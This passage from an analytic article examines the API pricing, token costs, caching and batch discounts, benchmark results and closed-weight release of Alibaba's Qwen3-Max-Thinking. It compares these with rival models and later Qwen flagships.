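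This made it worth trimming inputs that were slightly too long. Splitting a document was sometimes cheaper too. One request with 60,000 input tokens, 5,000 reasoning tokens and 1,000 answer tokens cost $0.216. Two requests with 30,000 input tokens each cost $0.144 together, even if each also used 5,000 reasoning tokens and 1,000 answer tokens. But the model would not have processed the two halves together, so splitting suited tasks like summarizing chapters better than checking a contract for contradictions.

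Long conversations could also reach the second tier. By default, the API does not carry over earlier messages, so the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with each new message. If each question and its answer together added 4,000 tokens, the ninth request would contain more than 32,000 tokens of input, and every token in it would cost twice as much as in the eighth.

The exact thresholds in February are uncertain. The later price list defines K as 1,000, but in the February list the top tier ended at 252K and the longest permitted input was 258,048 tokens, which is exactly 252 × 1,024. If K meant 1,024 at the time, the first price increase came at 32,768 tokens. An input below 32,000 tokens avoided the increase under either definition.

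### How much could the reasoning cost?

Developers could count the input tokens before sending a request, but they couldn't know how many tokens the model would write. In Alibaba Cloud's examples, three runs of the question "Who are you" produced 221, 288 and 405 output tokens. Those runs used the cheaper qwen-plus model, but they show that the output cost of nearly identical requests could almost double from one run to the next.

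The model's limits on reasoning and answers totaled 114,688 tokens, so the output for one request cost at most $0.69 in the lowest tier, including $0.49 for the reasoning. The maximum was $1.38 in the second tier and $1.72 in the third.

The most expensive possible request without tools combined the maximum output with about 147,000 input tokens, the most that still fitted into the context window. It cost $2.16, 36 times as much as the worked example, and few requests would have come close to that.

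A thinking budget lowered the maximum cost of a request's reasoning. In the worked example, a budget of 2,000 tokens would have cut the cost of reasoning from $0.030 to $0.012 and the whole bill by 30 per cent, from $0.060 to $0.042. A budget of 5,000 would have saved nothing on that request, but it would have limited the cost of reasoning for any request in the lowest tier to three cents, instead of 49. A developer who was happy with the model's usual answers could set a fairly generous budget to limit the cost of the occasional very long one, with little effect on the others.

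In Alibaba's demonstration of a 50-token thinking budget, the model produced 138 output tokens, compared with 405 in the longest run without a budget. Part of that difference was luck, because the answer itself was also shorter, at 88 tokens instead of 149.

Alibaba billed hourly, and its console showed token use about an hour after a call. An account could use a million tokens a minute, which cost almost $10 at the most expensive mix of input and output, before tool fees. A faulty program that kept sending requests could therefore have spent several hundred dollars before the console showed it. The API's replies included token counts, so a developer could have the program add them up as they arrived and stop at a limit.

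### Did thinking have a higher price?

Qwen3-Max had the same price per token with thinking on or off, so thinking cost more only because the model wrote more tokens. Without the 5,000 reasoning tokens, the worked example would have cost $0.030 instead of $0.060.

Alibaba priced Qwen-Plus, its middle-grade model, differently. International customers of Alibaba Cloud paid $0.40 per million input tokens. Output cost $1.20 per million tokens without thinking and $4.00 with thinking. The higher price applied to the answer as well as the reasoning. If the model was in thinking mode but wrote no reasoning, Alibaba charged the lower price.

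With the same number of tokens, the worked example would have cost:

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $0.030 | $0.060 |
| Qwen-Plus | $0.009 | $0.032 |

Thinking doubled the cost of the request on Max and multiplied it by about three and a half on Plus. About three quarters of the increase on Plus came from the higher price per token, and the rest from the extra tokens. The comparison between models is rough, because the two would not write exactly the same amount. It suggests that a developer could get a reasoned answer from Plus, the middle grade, for about the price of a direct answer from Max, the top one.

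Plus was much cheaper for long documents, because its price did not rise until the input passed 256K tokens. For a 40,000-token report, Plus with thinking cost $0.040 and Max cost $0.168, more than four times as much. For the 20,000-token report, Max cost less than twice as much as Plus.

### Prices in mainland China

Customers of the mainland China service paid far less for the same model. They also paid less than they had for the September 2025 snapshot, which Alibaba continued to sell at its old price. The February list gives these dollar prices per million tokens, with input first and output second:

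| Input tokens in the request | January 2026 snapshot | September 2025 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 32K | $0.359 / $1.434 | $0.861 / $3.441 |
| 32K to 128K | $0.574 / $2.294 | $1.434 / $5.735 |
| 128K to 252K | $1.004 / $4.014 | $2.151 / $8.602 |

The worked example cost about $0.016 in mainland China, roughly a quarter of the International price. With 40,000 input tokens it cost $0.037, less than a quarter of the International price, because the mainland price rose by only 60 per cent at the first threshold. These dollar amounts are converted from yuan. Alibaba Cloud lists the lowest tier at 2.5 yuan for input and 10 yuan for output, compared with 6 and 24 yuan for the September snapshot.

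That was a cut of 58 per cent in the lowest tier. A Chinese customer could therefore switch from the September model's direct answers to the January model's reasoned answers and pay less. For the 20,000-token report, the cost fell from about $0.021 to $0.016. An International customer who made the same switch paid twice as much, $0.060 instead of $0.030, because the price per token there had not changed.

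The cut also brought Max's price close to that of Plus. In mainland China, Qwen-Plus in thinking mode cost $1.147 per million output tokens. The September version of Max cost three times as much, and the January version cost only 25% more than Plus.

Hong Kong Polytechnic University charged users in credits and, like Alibaba, counted reasoning as output (PolyU, 2026). The worked example would have cost a user there about 16 credits. The monthly allowance in the university's own example, 1,850 credits, was enough for 117 such requests.

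Alibaba Cloud's price lists give no reason why mainland customers paid less or why the January model was cheaper there. Cheaper computing in China and stronger competition at home are plausible reasons. The later price list slightly supports the first. By then, using the undated name qwen3-max cost the same in mainland China as in Global mode, where Alibaba could run the model in any country. The International and European Union modes, which exclude computing in mainland China, still cost about three and a half times as much for input and more than four times as much for output. But where the model ran can't have been the only reason, because in February Alibaba had charged Global customers the full International price although it could already run their requests anywhere.

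### What the tools added

Web search was the only one of the three built-in tools with a separate fee. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Web search* (2026), a guide from the week of the launch, International customers paid $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each. The mainland price was $0.57 per 1,000. Page extraction was free "for a limited time", and the code interpreter was also temporarily free in March.

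Even free tools made a request more expensive, because Alibaba charged the normal input price for the text of the pages that the model retrieved. One of Alibaba's examples is a short request for the company's share price. It used one search, 2,004 input tokens, most of them presumably search results, and 203 output tokens. At International prices it cost about $0.0136, and the search fee accounted for almost three quarters of that.

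Qwen's *Web search* guide describes two settings. With "agent", the model decides when and how often to search. With "agent_max", which requires thinking mode on Qwen3-Max, it may run several searches and read full pages. "agent_max" suits research, but its costs are harder to predict.

On a plain reading of the rules, retrieved text could also push a request into a higher price tier. Alibaba set the tier by total input, and according to Alibaba Cloud's *Web extractor* (2026), the tool appends the extracted text to the prompt. If the model in the worked example had run three searches and added 15,000 tokens of web pages to the 20,000-token report, the input would have cost $0.084 at second-tier prices, the output $0.072 and the searches $0.030. The total would have been $0.186, about three times the cost without tools.

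The calculation is less certain when the model works in several steps. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Code interpreter* (2026), a request with this tool triggers several runs of the model, and the reported token count is the sum of them all. In one example, the model is asked to calculate 123 to the power of 21. It had used 287 input tokens when it called the tool, and the count rose to 734 once it started work on the result. The extra 447 tokens are about what we would expect if the model reread the original prompt along with its code and the result.

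This second reading would have been expensive with a long document. If the model ran code once while working on the 20,000-token report, the input would have risen to at least 40,000 tokens. Alibaba's guide does not specify whether the price tier depended on each reading or on the sum. The request cost about $0.084 if the tier depended on each reading, or about $0.168 if the sum moved it into the second tier. A developer with inputs of more than about 16,000 tokens would have needed to check a real bill before relying on either figure.

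Even a simple question used more input when tools were available, probably because the input included a description of each tool. With all three tools turned on, "What is 12 to the power of 3?" used 1,160 input tokens and 195 output tokens, including the extra run for the code interpreter, and cost about a quarter of a cent.

### Discounts for repeated text

Developers often send the same text many times, for example when customers ask different questions about one manual. With context caching, Alibaba stores the result of processing the start of a request and reuses it when another request begins with the same text. Alibaba Cloud's *Context cache* (2026), dated 24 March, describes two main types:

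- Implicit caching works automatically. Reused input costs 20 per cent of the normal price, but Alibaba does not guarantee that the system will find a match.
- With explicit caching, the developer marks the text to store. Storing it costs 125 per cent of the normal input price, and each reuse costs 10 per cent. The stored text expires after five minutes, but each reuse restarts the clock.

A similar "session cache", with the same prices as explicit caching, handled this automatically for conversations through the Responses API.

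Explicit caching saved money from the second request. Storing a text and reusing it once cost 135 per cent of the price of one normal reading, compared with 200 per cent for reading it twice without caching. Storing a text and never reusing it cost 25 per cent more than a normal reading.

The order of the text mattered because the system looks for matches from the beginning. A program could reuse the manual if it put the manual first and the question last, but not if it started with a different question each time.

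Ten questions about the same 20,000-token report, asked in quick succession and each using as many reasoning and answer tokens as the worked example, cost $0.60 without caching, of which $0.24 was for input and $0.36 for output. Explicit caching cut the input cost to about $0.05 and the total to $0.41, but left the output cost unchanged. Caching therefore saved a smaller share of the bill with a reasoning model than with one that answered directly, because output made up more of the bill.

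Caching probably did not keep a long request out of the higher price tiers, because Alibaba counts reused tokens in the total input that determines the tier.

### Half-price batches, and a catch in the model's name

Developers who did not need immediate replies could submit many requests in a file as a batch. On models that supported batches, Alibaba halved the price of input and output, but developers could not combine this discount with caching.

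The ten questions would have cost $0.30 as a batch and $0.41 with caching. Batches were cheaper for requests with a lot of reasoning. Once a text was in the explicit cache, caching was cheaper than a batch only if the input, at normal prices, cost more than 1.25 times as much as the output. Caching would have suited someone who asked for one-line answers about a long document.

In its documentation, however, Alibaba offered these discounts for the general name qwen3-max and not for the dated snapshot:

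| Discount | qwen3-max | qwen3-max-2026-01-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit caching | Yes | No, snapshots excluded |
| Explicit caching | Yes | Not listed |
| Half-price batches, mainland China | Yes | Not listed |
| Half-price batches, International | Not listed in February 2026 | Not listed |

In February, both names referred to the same model at the same basic price in the International and mainland China services. A developer who chose the snapshot to keep the model from changing therefore gave up the discounts, at least according to Alibaba's documents.

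However, LLM Gateway, a reseller, lists cached input to the dated snapshot at $0.24 per million tokens, exactly 20 per cent of the normal price. The reseller may have copied the figure from the price listed under the general model name, or Alibaba may have given the discount in practice. Alibaba's documentation is better evidence of what customers could count on. A developer could check by looking at the number of cached tokens in the API's replies.

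ModelSmarter, an unofficial catalogue, lists a batch price of $0.60 per million input tokens for qwen3-max in the International service, copied from Alibaba's site on 8 June 2026. Alibaba had probably extended the batch discount on qwen3-max to International customers by then. Alibaba's February list mentions half-price batches for the older qwen-max and for qwen-plus in the same service but not for qwen3-max, and the omission was probably deliberate.

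## Was it cheap compared with other models?

For short inputs, Qwen3-Max-Thinking cost about half as much as GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, two of the leading American models in January 2026. It cost about seven times as much as DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model that scored slightly higher in independent tests. For inputs longer than about 32,000 tokens, it was usually no cheaper than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro.

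These were the list prices per million tokens in January 2026, with Qwen at its International price:

| Model | Maker | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, up to 32K input | Alibaba | $1.20 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | $1.75 | $14.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, up to 200K input | Google | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | $0.28 | $0.42 |

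The prices for the American models come from their makers: OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.2*, Google's launch post *Start building with Gemini 3* and Anthropic's launch post *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. The DeepSeek price is slightly less certain because heise's *DeepSeek cuts API prices by 50 per cent and introduces V3.2-Exp* gives it for an experimental version, which the finished V3.2 replaced on 1 December. DeepSeek (2025) announced the replacement without mentioning a new price, and in late January VentureBeat still listed $0.28 and $0.42 under the experimental version's name.

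VentureBeat's table of rival models also has a "Total Cost" column, with $7.20 for Qwen, $14.00 for Gemini, $15.75 for GPT-5.2 and $30.00 for Opus. Each figure is the input price plus the output price, which is the cost of a million tokens of each. Few tasks use equal amounts of both. In the worked example of a 20,000-token report, 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, the input was more than three times as long as the output.

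The sum can even rank models in the wrong order. Gemini has a lower sum than GPT-5.2, but if each model wrote only 500 tokens about the same report, GPT-5.2 would have cost $0.042 and Gemini $0.046. The table's $1.60 for Qwen-Plus uses the output price without thinking. With thinking, the sum would have been $4.40.

### The same request on five models

Comparing the cost of the same request on every model is fairer. The first cost column below uses the worked example, and the second uses a report twice as long with the same 6,000 tokens of output.

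| Model | 20,000 input tokens | 40,000 input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.008 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | $0.060 | $0.168 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $0.112 | $0.152 |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.119 | $0.154 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.250 | $0.350 |

Doubling the length of the report raised the GPT-5.2 bill by 29 per cent but nearly tripled the Qwen bill, because the longer report fell into Alibaba's second price tier.

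In that second tier, Alibaba charged the same $12 per million output tokens as Google and 40 cents more per million input tokens, so Gemini was cheaper whatever the mix of input and output. Compared with GPT-5.2, Qwen cost 65 cents more per million input tokens and $2 less per million output tokens. With a 40,000-token report as input, Qwen was cheaper than GPT-5.2 only if the output exceeded 13,000 tokens, about twice the amount in the example.

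Above 128K input tokens, Qwen's input and output prices were both higher than GPT-5.2's. With 150,000 input tokens and the usual 6,000 of output, Qwen cost $0.54, Gemini $0.37 and GPT-5.2 $0.35. Above 200,000 input tokens, Qwen was again cheaper than Gemini, for which Google then charged $4 for input and $18 for output. At 210,000 input tokens, Qwen cost $0.72, Gemini $0.95 and GPT-5.2 $0.45.

Opus was the exception among the American models, because Qwen was cheaper at every input length that Opus accepted. Qwen cost 24 per cent as much as Opus in the lowest tier, 48 per cent in the second and 60 per cent in the third.

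Customers of the mainland China service paid much less, about $0.016 for the shorter request, but this was still about twice what DeepSeek charged.

Discounts for repeated text did little to change the comparison. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek all charged a tenth of the normal price for reused input, though Google also charged for storage. For ten questions about the same 20,000-token report, caching lowered the GPT-5.2 bill from $1.19 to $0.91, which was still more than twice Qwen's $0.41 with explicit caching.

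### How much did each model write?

All these calculations use the same number of tokens for every model. Actual counts differ because each company's software splits text into tokens differently and some models reason at greater length than others. Token use also depended on the settings. OpenAI offered five levels of reasoning for GPT-5.2, from none (the default) to "xhigh", and Anthropic had a similar "effort" setting for Opus.

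A price per token can be misleading. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, with 76 per cent fewer output tokens. Opus's output cost $25 per million tokens and Sonnet's cost $15, so the output bill was 60 per cent lower with Opus.

For the 20,000-token report, GPT-5.2 would have matched Qwen's six cents if it had written about 1,800 tokens instead of 6,000, and Gemini would have matched it with about 1,700. Both could write that little on an easy question, particularly with less reasoning. Opus would have cost more than Qwen however little it wrote, because the input alone cost ten cents. DeepSeek would have had to write about 130,000 tokens, more than 20 times as many as Qwen, to cost as much.

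Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, runs each model through the same set of tests and combines the results into a score called the Intelligence Index. Its *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026), published on 29 January, reports that the model generated 86 million output tokens to complete the tests, including 79 million reasoning tokens.

The November preview had generated 30 million tokens. At $6 per million, the output bill rose from about $180 to $516, although Alibaba had not changed the price per token. The real bill would have been somewhat higher because one of the tests uses long documents, for which Alibaba charges a higher rate.

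Qwen's token count was not unusual among Chinese reasoning models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 generated 89 million tokens, and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 generated 167 million. Artificial Analysis did not include token counts for GPT-5.2, Gemini or Opus, so the test does not show whether Qwen kept its price advantage over them on short inputs.

Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3 Max Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that the September 2025 version, which answers without thinking, generated 13 million tokens and cost $196.60 to test. Output at $6 per million would account for $78 of that, and input presumably for most of the rest. If the January model used about the same amount of input, testing it with thinking on cost around $635, a little over three times as much. The score rose from 31 to 40, though other changes to the model may explain some of the improvement.

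### Scores and value for money

The January scores on the Intelligence Index were:

| Model | Score | Output tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | 89 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42 | Not given |
| GLM-4.7 | 42 | 167 million |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 40 | 86 million |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 40 | Not given |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking preview | 32 | 30 million |

The finished Qwen model was a clear improvement on its preview, but Kimi scored seven points higher with almost the same number of tokens. Qwen's price compares worst with that of DeepSeek, which scored two points higher. Qwen's 86 million tokens cost $516, but would have cost $36 at DeepSeek's output price. DeepSeek would have had to write about 1.2 billion tokens to cost as much as Qwen, and the highest reported count for any of the models was GLM-4.7's 167 million.

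A two-point difference on a combined score is small, and Qwen scored higher on some individual tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis measured 26 per cent for Qwen and 22 per cent for DeepSeek. On IFBench, which tests following detailed instructions, Qwen scored 71 per cent, Kimi 70 and GLM-4.7 68. A developer whose program needed answers in a strict format might reasonably have paid more for Qwen.

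Qwen did worse than DeepSeek and Kimi on factual reliability. The AA-Omniscience test adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines to answer. Qwen scored -34, which means it gave considerably more wrong answers than right ones on these hard questions. DeepSeek scored -23 and Kimi -11. For work that depends on facts from the model's memory, checking the answers could easily cost more than the tokens.

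Artificial Analysis also tested the models on realistic office work, such as preparing presentations, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. Qwen's rating rose from 958 for the preview to 1170. DeepSeek's was nearly the same, at 1186, and Kimi's was 1316. Under the standard Elo formula, Kimi's 146-point lead over Qwen means it would win about 70 per cent of their match-ups.

### Why did Alibaba's own results look better?

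Qwen3-Max-Thinking beat DeepSeek V3.2 on 17 of the 19 benchmarks in Alibaba Cloud's table, but DeepSeek scored higher on the Intelligence Index.

The two sets of results mostly agree on the tests they share. Alibaba reported 70.9 on IFBench, almost the same as the independent figure. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, it reported 30.2 for Qwen and 25.1 for DeepSeek. Artificial Analysis got lower scores for both, with a similar gap. The choice of tests made more difference. Alibaba's table included several tests of mathematics and instruction following, where Qwen did well, and left out AA-Omniscience and the office-work test, where DeepSeek was ahead.

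Alibaba described the model as comparable to the American leaders, which fits its benchmark table if "comparable" can mean somewhat behind. Qwen had the highest score of the five models on four of the 19 benchmarks. It beat GPT-5.2 on seven of the 18 benchmarks where Alibaba listed scores for both. Its weaker results included software work, where it scored 75.3 on SWE-bench Verified, against 80.9 for Opus and 80.0 for GPT-5.2. VentureBeat praised the model's coding based on its score of 90.2 on Arena-Hard v2, but Alibaba listed that test under instruction following and alignment.

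Judging by price and Alibaba's own scores, Qwen3-Max-Thinking looked like a reasonable choice for someone who wanted something close to GPT-5.2 for short inputs at half the price. There was little reason to choose it over DeepSeek unless the task called for one of Qwen's strengths.

### Heavy mode

Alibaba's most impressive scores came from heavy mode. The launch post leaves out the number of attempts and rounds, so the figures in this illustration are invented:

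1. The model makes two separate attempts at a hard question and writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning in each.
2. It extracts the useful findings from both attempts. On a geometry problem, these might be that two triangles are similar, that one approach led nowhere, and that the length of one side is still unknown.
3. It makes two new attempts, starting from those findings. It doesn't need to prove again that the triangles are similar, so it can concentrate on the missing length.
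4. It repeats this for two more rounds and then gives its answer.

Running eight attempts in parallel and combining the results, for example by choosing the most common answer, would use about the same 80,000 reasoning tokens, but the model could not use findings from one attempt in another.

The summaries matter because the model can only read a limited amount of text. If each round began with everything written so far, the fourth would start with 60,000 tokens of old reasoning. A page of findings leaves more room for new work. But a mistake in the findings could mislead every later round, and Alibaba does not describe how the method guards against that.

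Alibaba reported results on five tests. The last column gives the best score of any rival in its main table.

| Test | Ordinary thinking | Parallel attempts | Heavy mode | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 87.4 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 92.4 (GPT-5.2) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.2 | 34.1 | 36.5 | 37.5 (Gemini) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 49.8 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 45.8 (Gemini) |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 90.7 (Gemini) |
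| IMO-AnswerBench | 83.9 | 89.5 | 91.5 | 86.3 (GPT-5.2) |

Heavy mode beat the best rival on four of the five tests, but the comparison is equal only if the rivals were also allowed several attempts. Ordinary thinking beat every rival on only one of the five, Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

More than half of the improvement over ordinary thinking usually came from making several attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, parallel attempts added 6.0 points and Alibaba's method added another 2.5. The exception was LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where parallel attempts added 2.1 points and Alibaba's method added another 3.4.

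VentureBeat wrote that heavy mode raised scores "without exploding token costs". That is true only compared with running attempts in parallel, which is already expensive. At $6 per million output tokens, the output in the invented example would cost six cents for one attempt and at least 48 cents for heavy mode.

There is no evidence that customers could use heavy mode, either in Qwen Chat or through the API. Alibaba's launch post announces automatic tool use in Qwen Chat but not heavy mode, and its API instructions cover only ordinary thinking. Alibaba also listed no price for heavy mode. OpenAI, by contrast, sold a stronger version of its model, GPT-5.2 Pro, at 12 times the normal price ($21 for input and $168 for output), according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*.

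A developer could have built something similar by sending a question several times, asking the model to summarize the attempts and sending the summary back with the question. This would have cost several times as much as one request and might not have reached Alibaba's scores. For anyone deciding whether to pay for the model, the relevant score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools was 49.8, not 58.3.

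### What did Alibaba's later flagships cost?

Alibaba replaced the model three times in 2026. Its later flagships have one price for all inputs up to a million tokens, so a slightly longer document no longer doubles the bill. This table shows International prices and applies them to the same two requests:

| Model | Input / output price per million | 20,000 input tokens | 40,000 input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
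| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, January | From $1.20 / $6.00 | $0.060 | $0.168 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, May | $2.50 / $7.50 | $0.095 | $0.145 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, August | $2.00 / $6.00 | $0.076 | $0.116 |
| Qwen4-Max, November | $1.50 / $4.50 | $0.057 | $0.087 |

Qwen4-Max costs almost the same as the January model did for the shorter report and about half as much for the longer one. The January model was cheaper only for short inputs with little output. With 20,000 input tokens, for example, Qwen4-Max becomes cheaper once the output passes 4,000 tokens.

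The flagship's price rose sharply in mainland China. Alibaba Cloud charges 10 yuan for input and 30 yuan for output on Qwen4-Max there, up from 2.5 and 10 yuan for short inputs to the January model. The 20,000-token request now costs 0.38 yuan, about three and a half times the 0.11 yuan it cost in January. International customers now pay less than 10% more than mainland customers for the same model. In January they paid almost four times as much for the 20,000-token request.

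Lower prices per token did not always mean lower bills. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Qwen3.8-Max cost $1.13 per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with $0.54 for Qwen3.7-Max. Alibaba had cut input and output prices by a fifth, so the newer model must have used roughly two and a half times as many tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored two points higher than Qwen3.8-Max and cost $0.86 per task.

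Qwen4-Max reversed this. 一水 (2026), in *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%*, reported that the model cost about 67 per cent less than Qwen3.8-Max to run through Artificial Analysis's tests. The 25 per cent price cut explains only part of that saving. According to Schock (2026), in *Qwen4-Max*, Alibaba also cut the price of reused input by 70 per cent, to $0.075 per million tokens. This makes a large difference to agents, which are programs that work through a task in many steps and reread much of the same text at each one.

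The rest of the saving came from using fewer tokens. 杨 (2026), in *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线*, reported that Qwen4-Max matched Qwen3.8-Max's performance on Work360, Alibaba's own test of professional tasks, with 24 to 35 per cent fewer tokens, depending on the reasoning setting. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) puts the average cost of a task on that test at 11.16 yuan (about $1.60), down from 26.58 yuan. This 58 per cent cut is broadly in line with the independent result.

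Like Qwen3.5-Plus, Qwen4-Max has thinking on by default, according to TrustList's directory entry *Qwen4-Max* (2026). So if a developer changed only the model name and the new model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the cost of a 1,000-token answer about a 20,000-token report could rise from $0.030 to $0.057.

Qwen4-Max scores 43 on the Intelligence Index, nine points more than Qwen3.8-Max. This score isn't directly comparable with the January model's 40, because Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index in October with harder tests. When the new index came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46.

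## What followed from keeping the weights closed?

Because no other company had the weights, customers could use Qwen3-Max-Thinking only as long as Alibaba kept it running. Alibaba stopped recommending the model within three months and probably withdrew it in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3 Max Thinking*, a reference page from April 2026 or later, still describes the weights as unavailable.

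Qwen released the downloadable Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and resell a model with few restrictions. A single command downloads and starts the 8-billion-parameter version. When the team released the first of these models in April 2025, it called them "our most advanced and intelligent systems to date". That stopped being true in September, when Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max but did not release its weights.

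By January 2026, Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 40 on the Intelligence Index, well above the 29 scored by the 235-billion-parameter reasoning model whose weights Alibaba had released. But other companies had released the weights of DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, which all scored higher than Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so people who wanted to download a strong model did not have to get it from Alibaba.

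The closed weights were part of why Artificial Analysis was lukewarm about the launch. It praised the improvement over the preview but complained that the model was behind its peers "and is not open weights". Better performance than open models can justify keeping a model closed, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking didn't outperform them, at least on Artificial Analysis's index.

There is little record of what developers thought of the closed weights at launch. The low use on OpenRouter in April could reflect a lack of interest, but the price and the scores could explain it equally well. A clearer complaint came in May, about a later model. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, described its writers as "saddened" by Alibaba's turn toward closed weights, though pleased that the smaller models were still open.

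### What customers could not do

Customers could not run the model on their own machines, so a hospital or defence contractor whose computers had no internet connection could not use it. Every prompt went to Alibaba, and customers had to rely on the company's promises about deleting data. With the weights, an American firm required to process its data in the United States could have rented machines there and run the model itself.

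Customers could not fine-tune the model themselves either. An insurer with thousands of old claims, sorted by its staff into the company's own categories, could train a downloadable model on them to sort new claims the same way, and Qwen recommends several free tools for this. With Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the insurer could only describe the categories in the prompt and add some examples. Instructions and examples totaling 5,000 tokens would cost 0.6 cents per request, or $180 a month for a thousand requests a day. That is affordable, but a prompt has room for far fewer examples than a training run.

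Keeping the weights closed also prevented competition between hosts. When a model's weights are public, many cloud companies can run it, and customers can choose between them on price, speed or privacy terms. Alibaba itself hosts other companies' open-weight models. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Model releases and updates*, Model Studio added Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 as a service run by Moonshot. On 5 November it added a second entry for the same model, which describes it as open-weight and does not name Moonshot as the host, so Alibaba was probably running that one.

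Companies that resold Qwen3-Max-Thinking could compete only by cutting their own margin. EmpirioLabs' *Qwen3 Max Thinking*, a reseller's product page, lists short inputs at $1.08 per million tokens and output at $5.52, which is 10 and 8 per cent below Alibaba's prices. The 20,000-token report with 6,000 tokens of output would have cost 5.5 cents there instead of six. But EmpirioLabs charged 1.5 cents for a web search, 50 per cent more than Alibaba, so a single search used up almost all of the saving. EmpirioLabs also could not offer stricter privacy than Alibaba.

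### Would many customers have used the weights?

Few customers could have run a model this large. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights fill the memory of 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, and the text being processed needs additional memory. The model's mixture-of-experts design saves computation but not much memory, because each token may need different weights.

Such chips usually come in servers of eight, so the customer would need two servers. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent (a round figure for illustration), the servers would cost about $23,000 a month. The same money would pay for roughly 384,000 API requests at six cents each, or 12,800 a day. A company with fewer requests would pay less with the API, even before paying engineers to run the servers. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the memory needed but might make the answers worse.

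Running a model also takes work beyond downloading it. In its notes on the smaller Qwen3 models, Qwen warns that two popular programs for serving them, SGLang and vLLM, discard the model's earlier reasoning when they process a request, which can make the model worse at tasks that need several tool calls. Another program, Ollama, had a default context of only 2,048 tokens, which Qwen warned could cause trouble. Alibaba's API customers did not have to find and fix such problems, and they also had the built-in tools.

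For most customers, the API would have been the practical choice even if Alibaba had published the weights. But open weights also help companies without their own servers. A small firm that can't run a trillion-parameter model itself can choose between ten companies that do, and if one of them drops the model, the firm can move to another.

### Why did Alibaba keep the weights?

The launch posts don't explain why the weights were kept closed. The closest thing to a reason is a line in the February model list, where Alibaba Cloud says its commercial models offer "the latest capabilities and improvements" compared with the open-source versions. That line describes what paying customers get without explaining why the best model had to be closed.

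In May 2026, DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* noted that the latest Max and Plus models were closed, that Alibaba had begun charging for its programming tool Qwen Code, and that the Qwen team's leadership had changed. DeepLearning.AI inferred that Alibaba wanted its top models to produce revenue rather than reach as many people as possible.

The revenue explanation is convincing, but the leadership changes explain little about the January release. Alibaba had kept Max models closed for well over a year, so releasing Qwen3-Max-Thinking without weights followed its usual practice for its top tier. DeepLearning.AI dates the start of the Max line to January 2025, and Alibaba Cloud lists a snapshot from September 2024.

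Alibaba's sales pitch also fits the revenue explanation. In a May 2026 press release, *Model, AI infrastructure updates, AI-native platform and agent products released*, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, Feifei Li, said the company offered AI tools and cloud infrastructure as well as powerful models. A customer who can get the best model only from Alibaba Cloud is more likely to buy tools and infrastructure there too. But Li was not explaining why the weights were withheld, and a cloud company can also make money by hosting open models.

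The best evidence came in August 2026, when Alibaba released the weights of a later Max model, Qwen3.8-Max. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, companies with revenue over $50 million a year need a separate licence from Alibaba to sell access to the model or a coding assistant built on it. These are the companies most likely to take business from Model Studio. Alibaba evidently cared about that business, and it is reasonable to think it already did in January.

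The release of Qwen3.8-Max also makes it unlikely that Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max's weights closed because too few people could run a trillion-parameter model. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, more than twice the minimum size Alibaba has given for Qwen3-Max.

### How long did Alibaba promise to keep a snapshot?

Developers who built on a dated snapshot could still lose access to it, because Alibaba promised only that it would stay the same while it was available. In February 2026, Alibaba Cloud told developers that it typically kept a snapshot for one month after releasing the next one.

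In practice, it often kept them for much longer than a month, though developers could not count on this. The September 2024 snapshot of the old qwen-max was still on the February 2026 list for mainland China, more than a year after its successor came out. The September 2025 snapshot of Qwen3-Max was still available in April 2026, three months after the January snapshot replaced it.

Alibaba Cloud later lengthened the notice it gives before withdrawing a snapshot. Its policy from August 2025, *Model deprecation* (2025), set a notice period of 30 days for snapshots and three months for the main version of a model. The current *Model decommissioning policy* classes dated snapshots as stable models, which get three months' notice. Preview models get 14 days.

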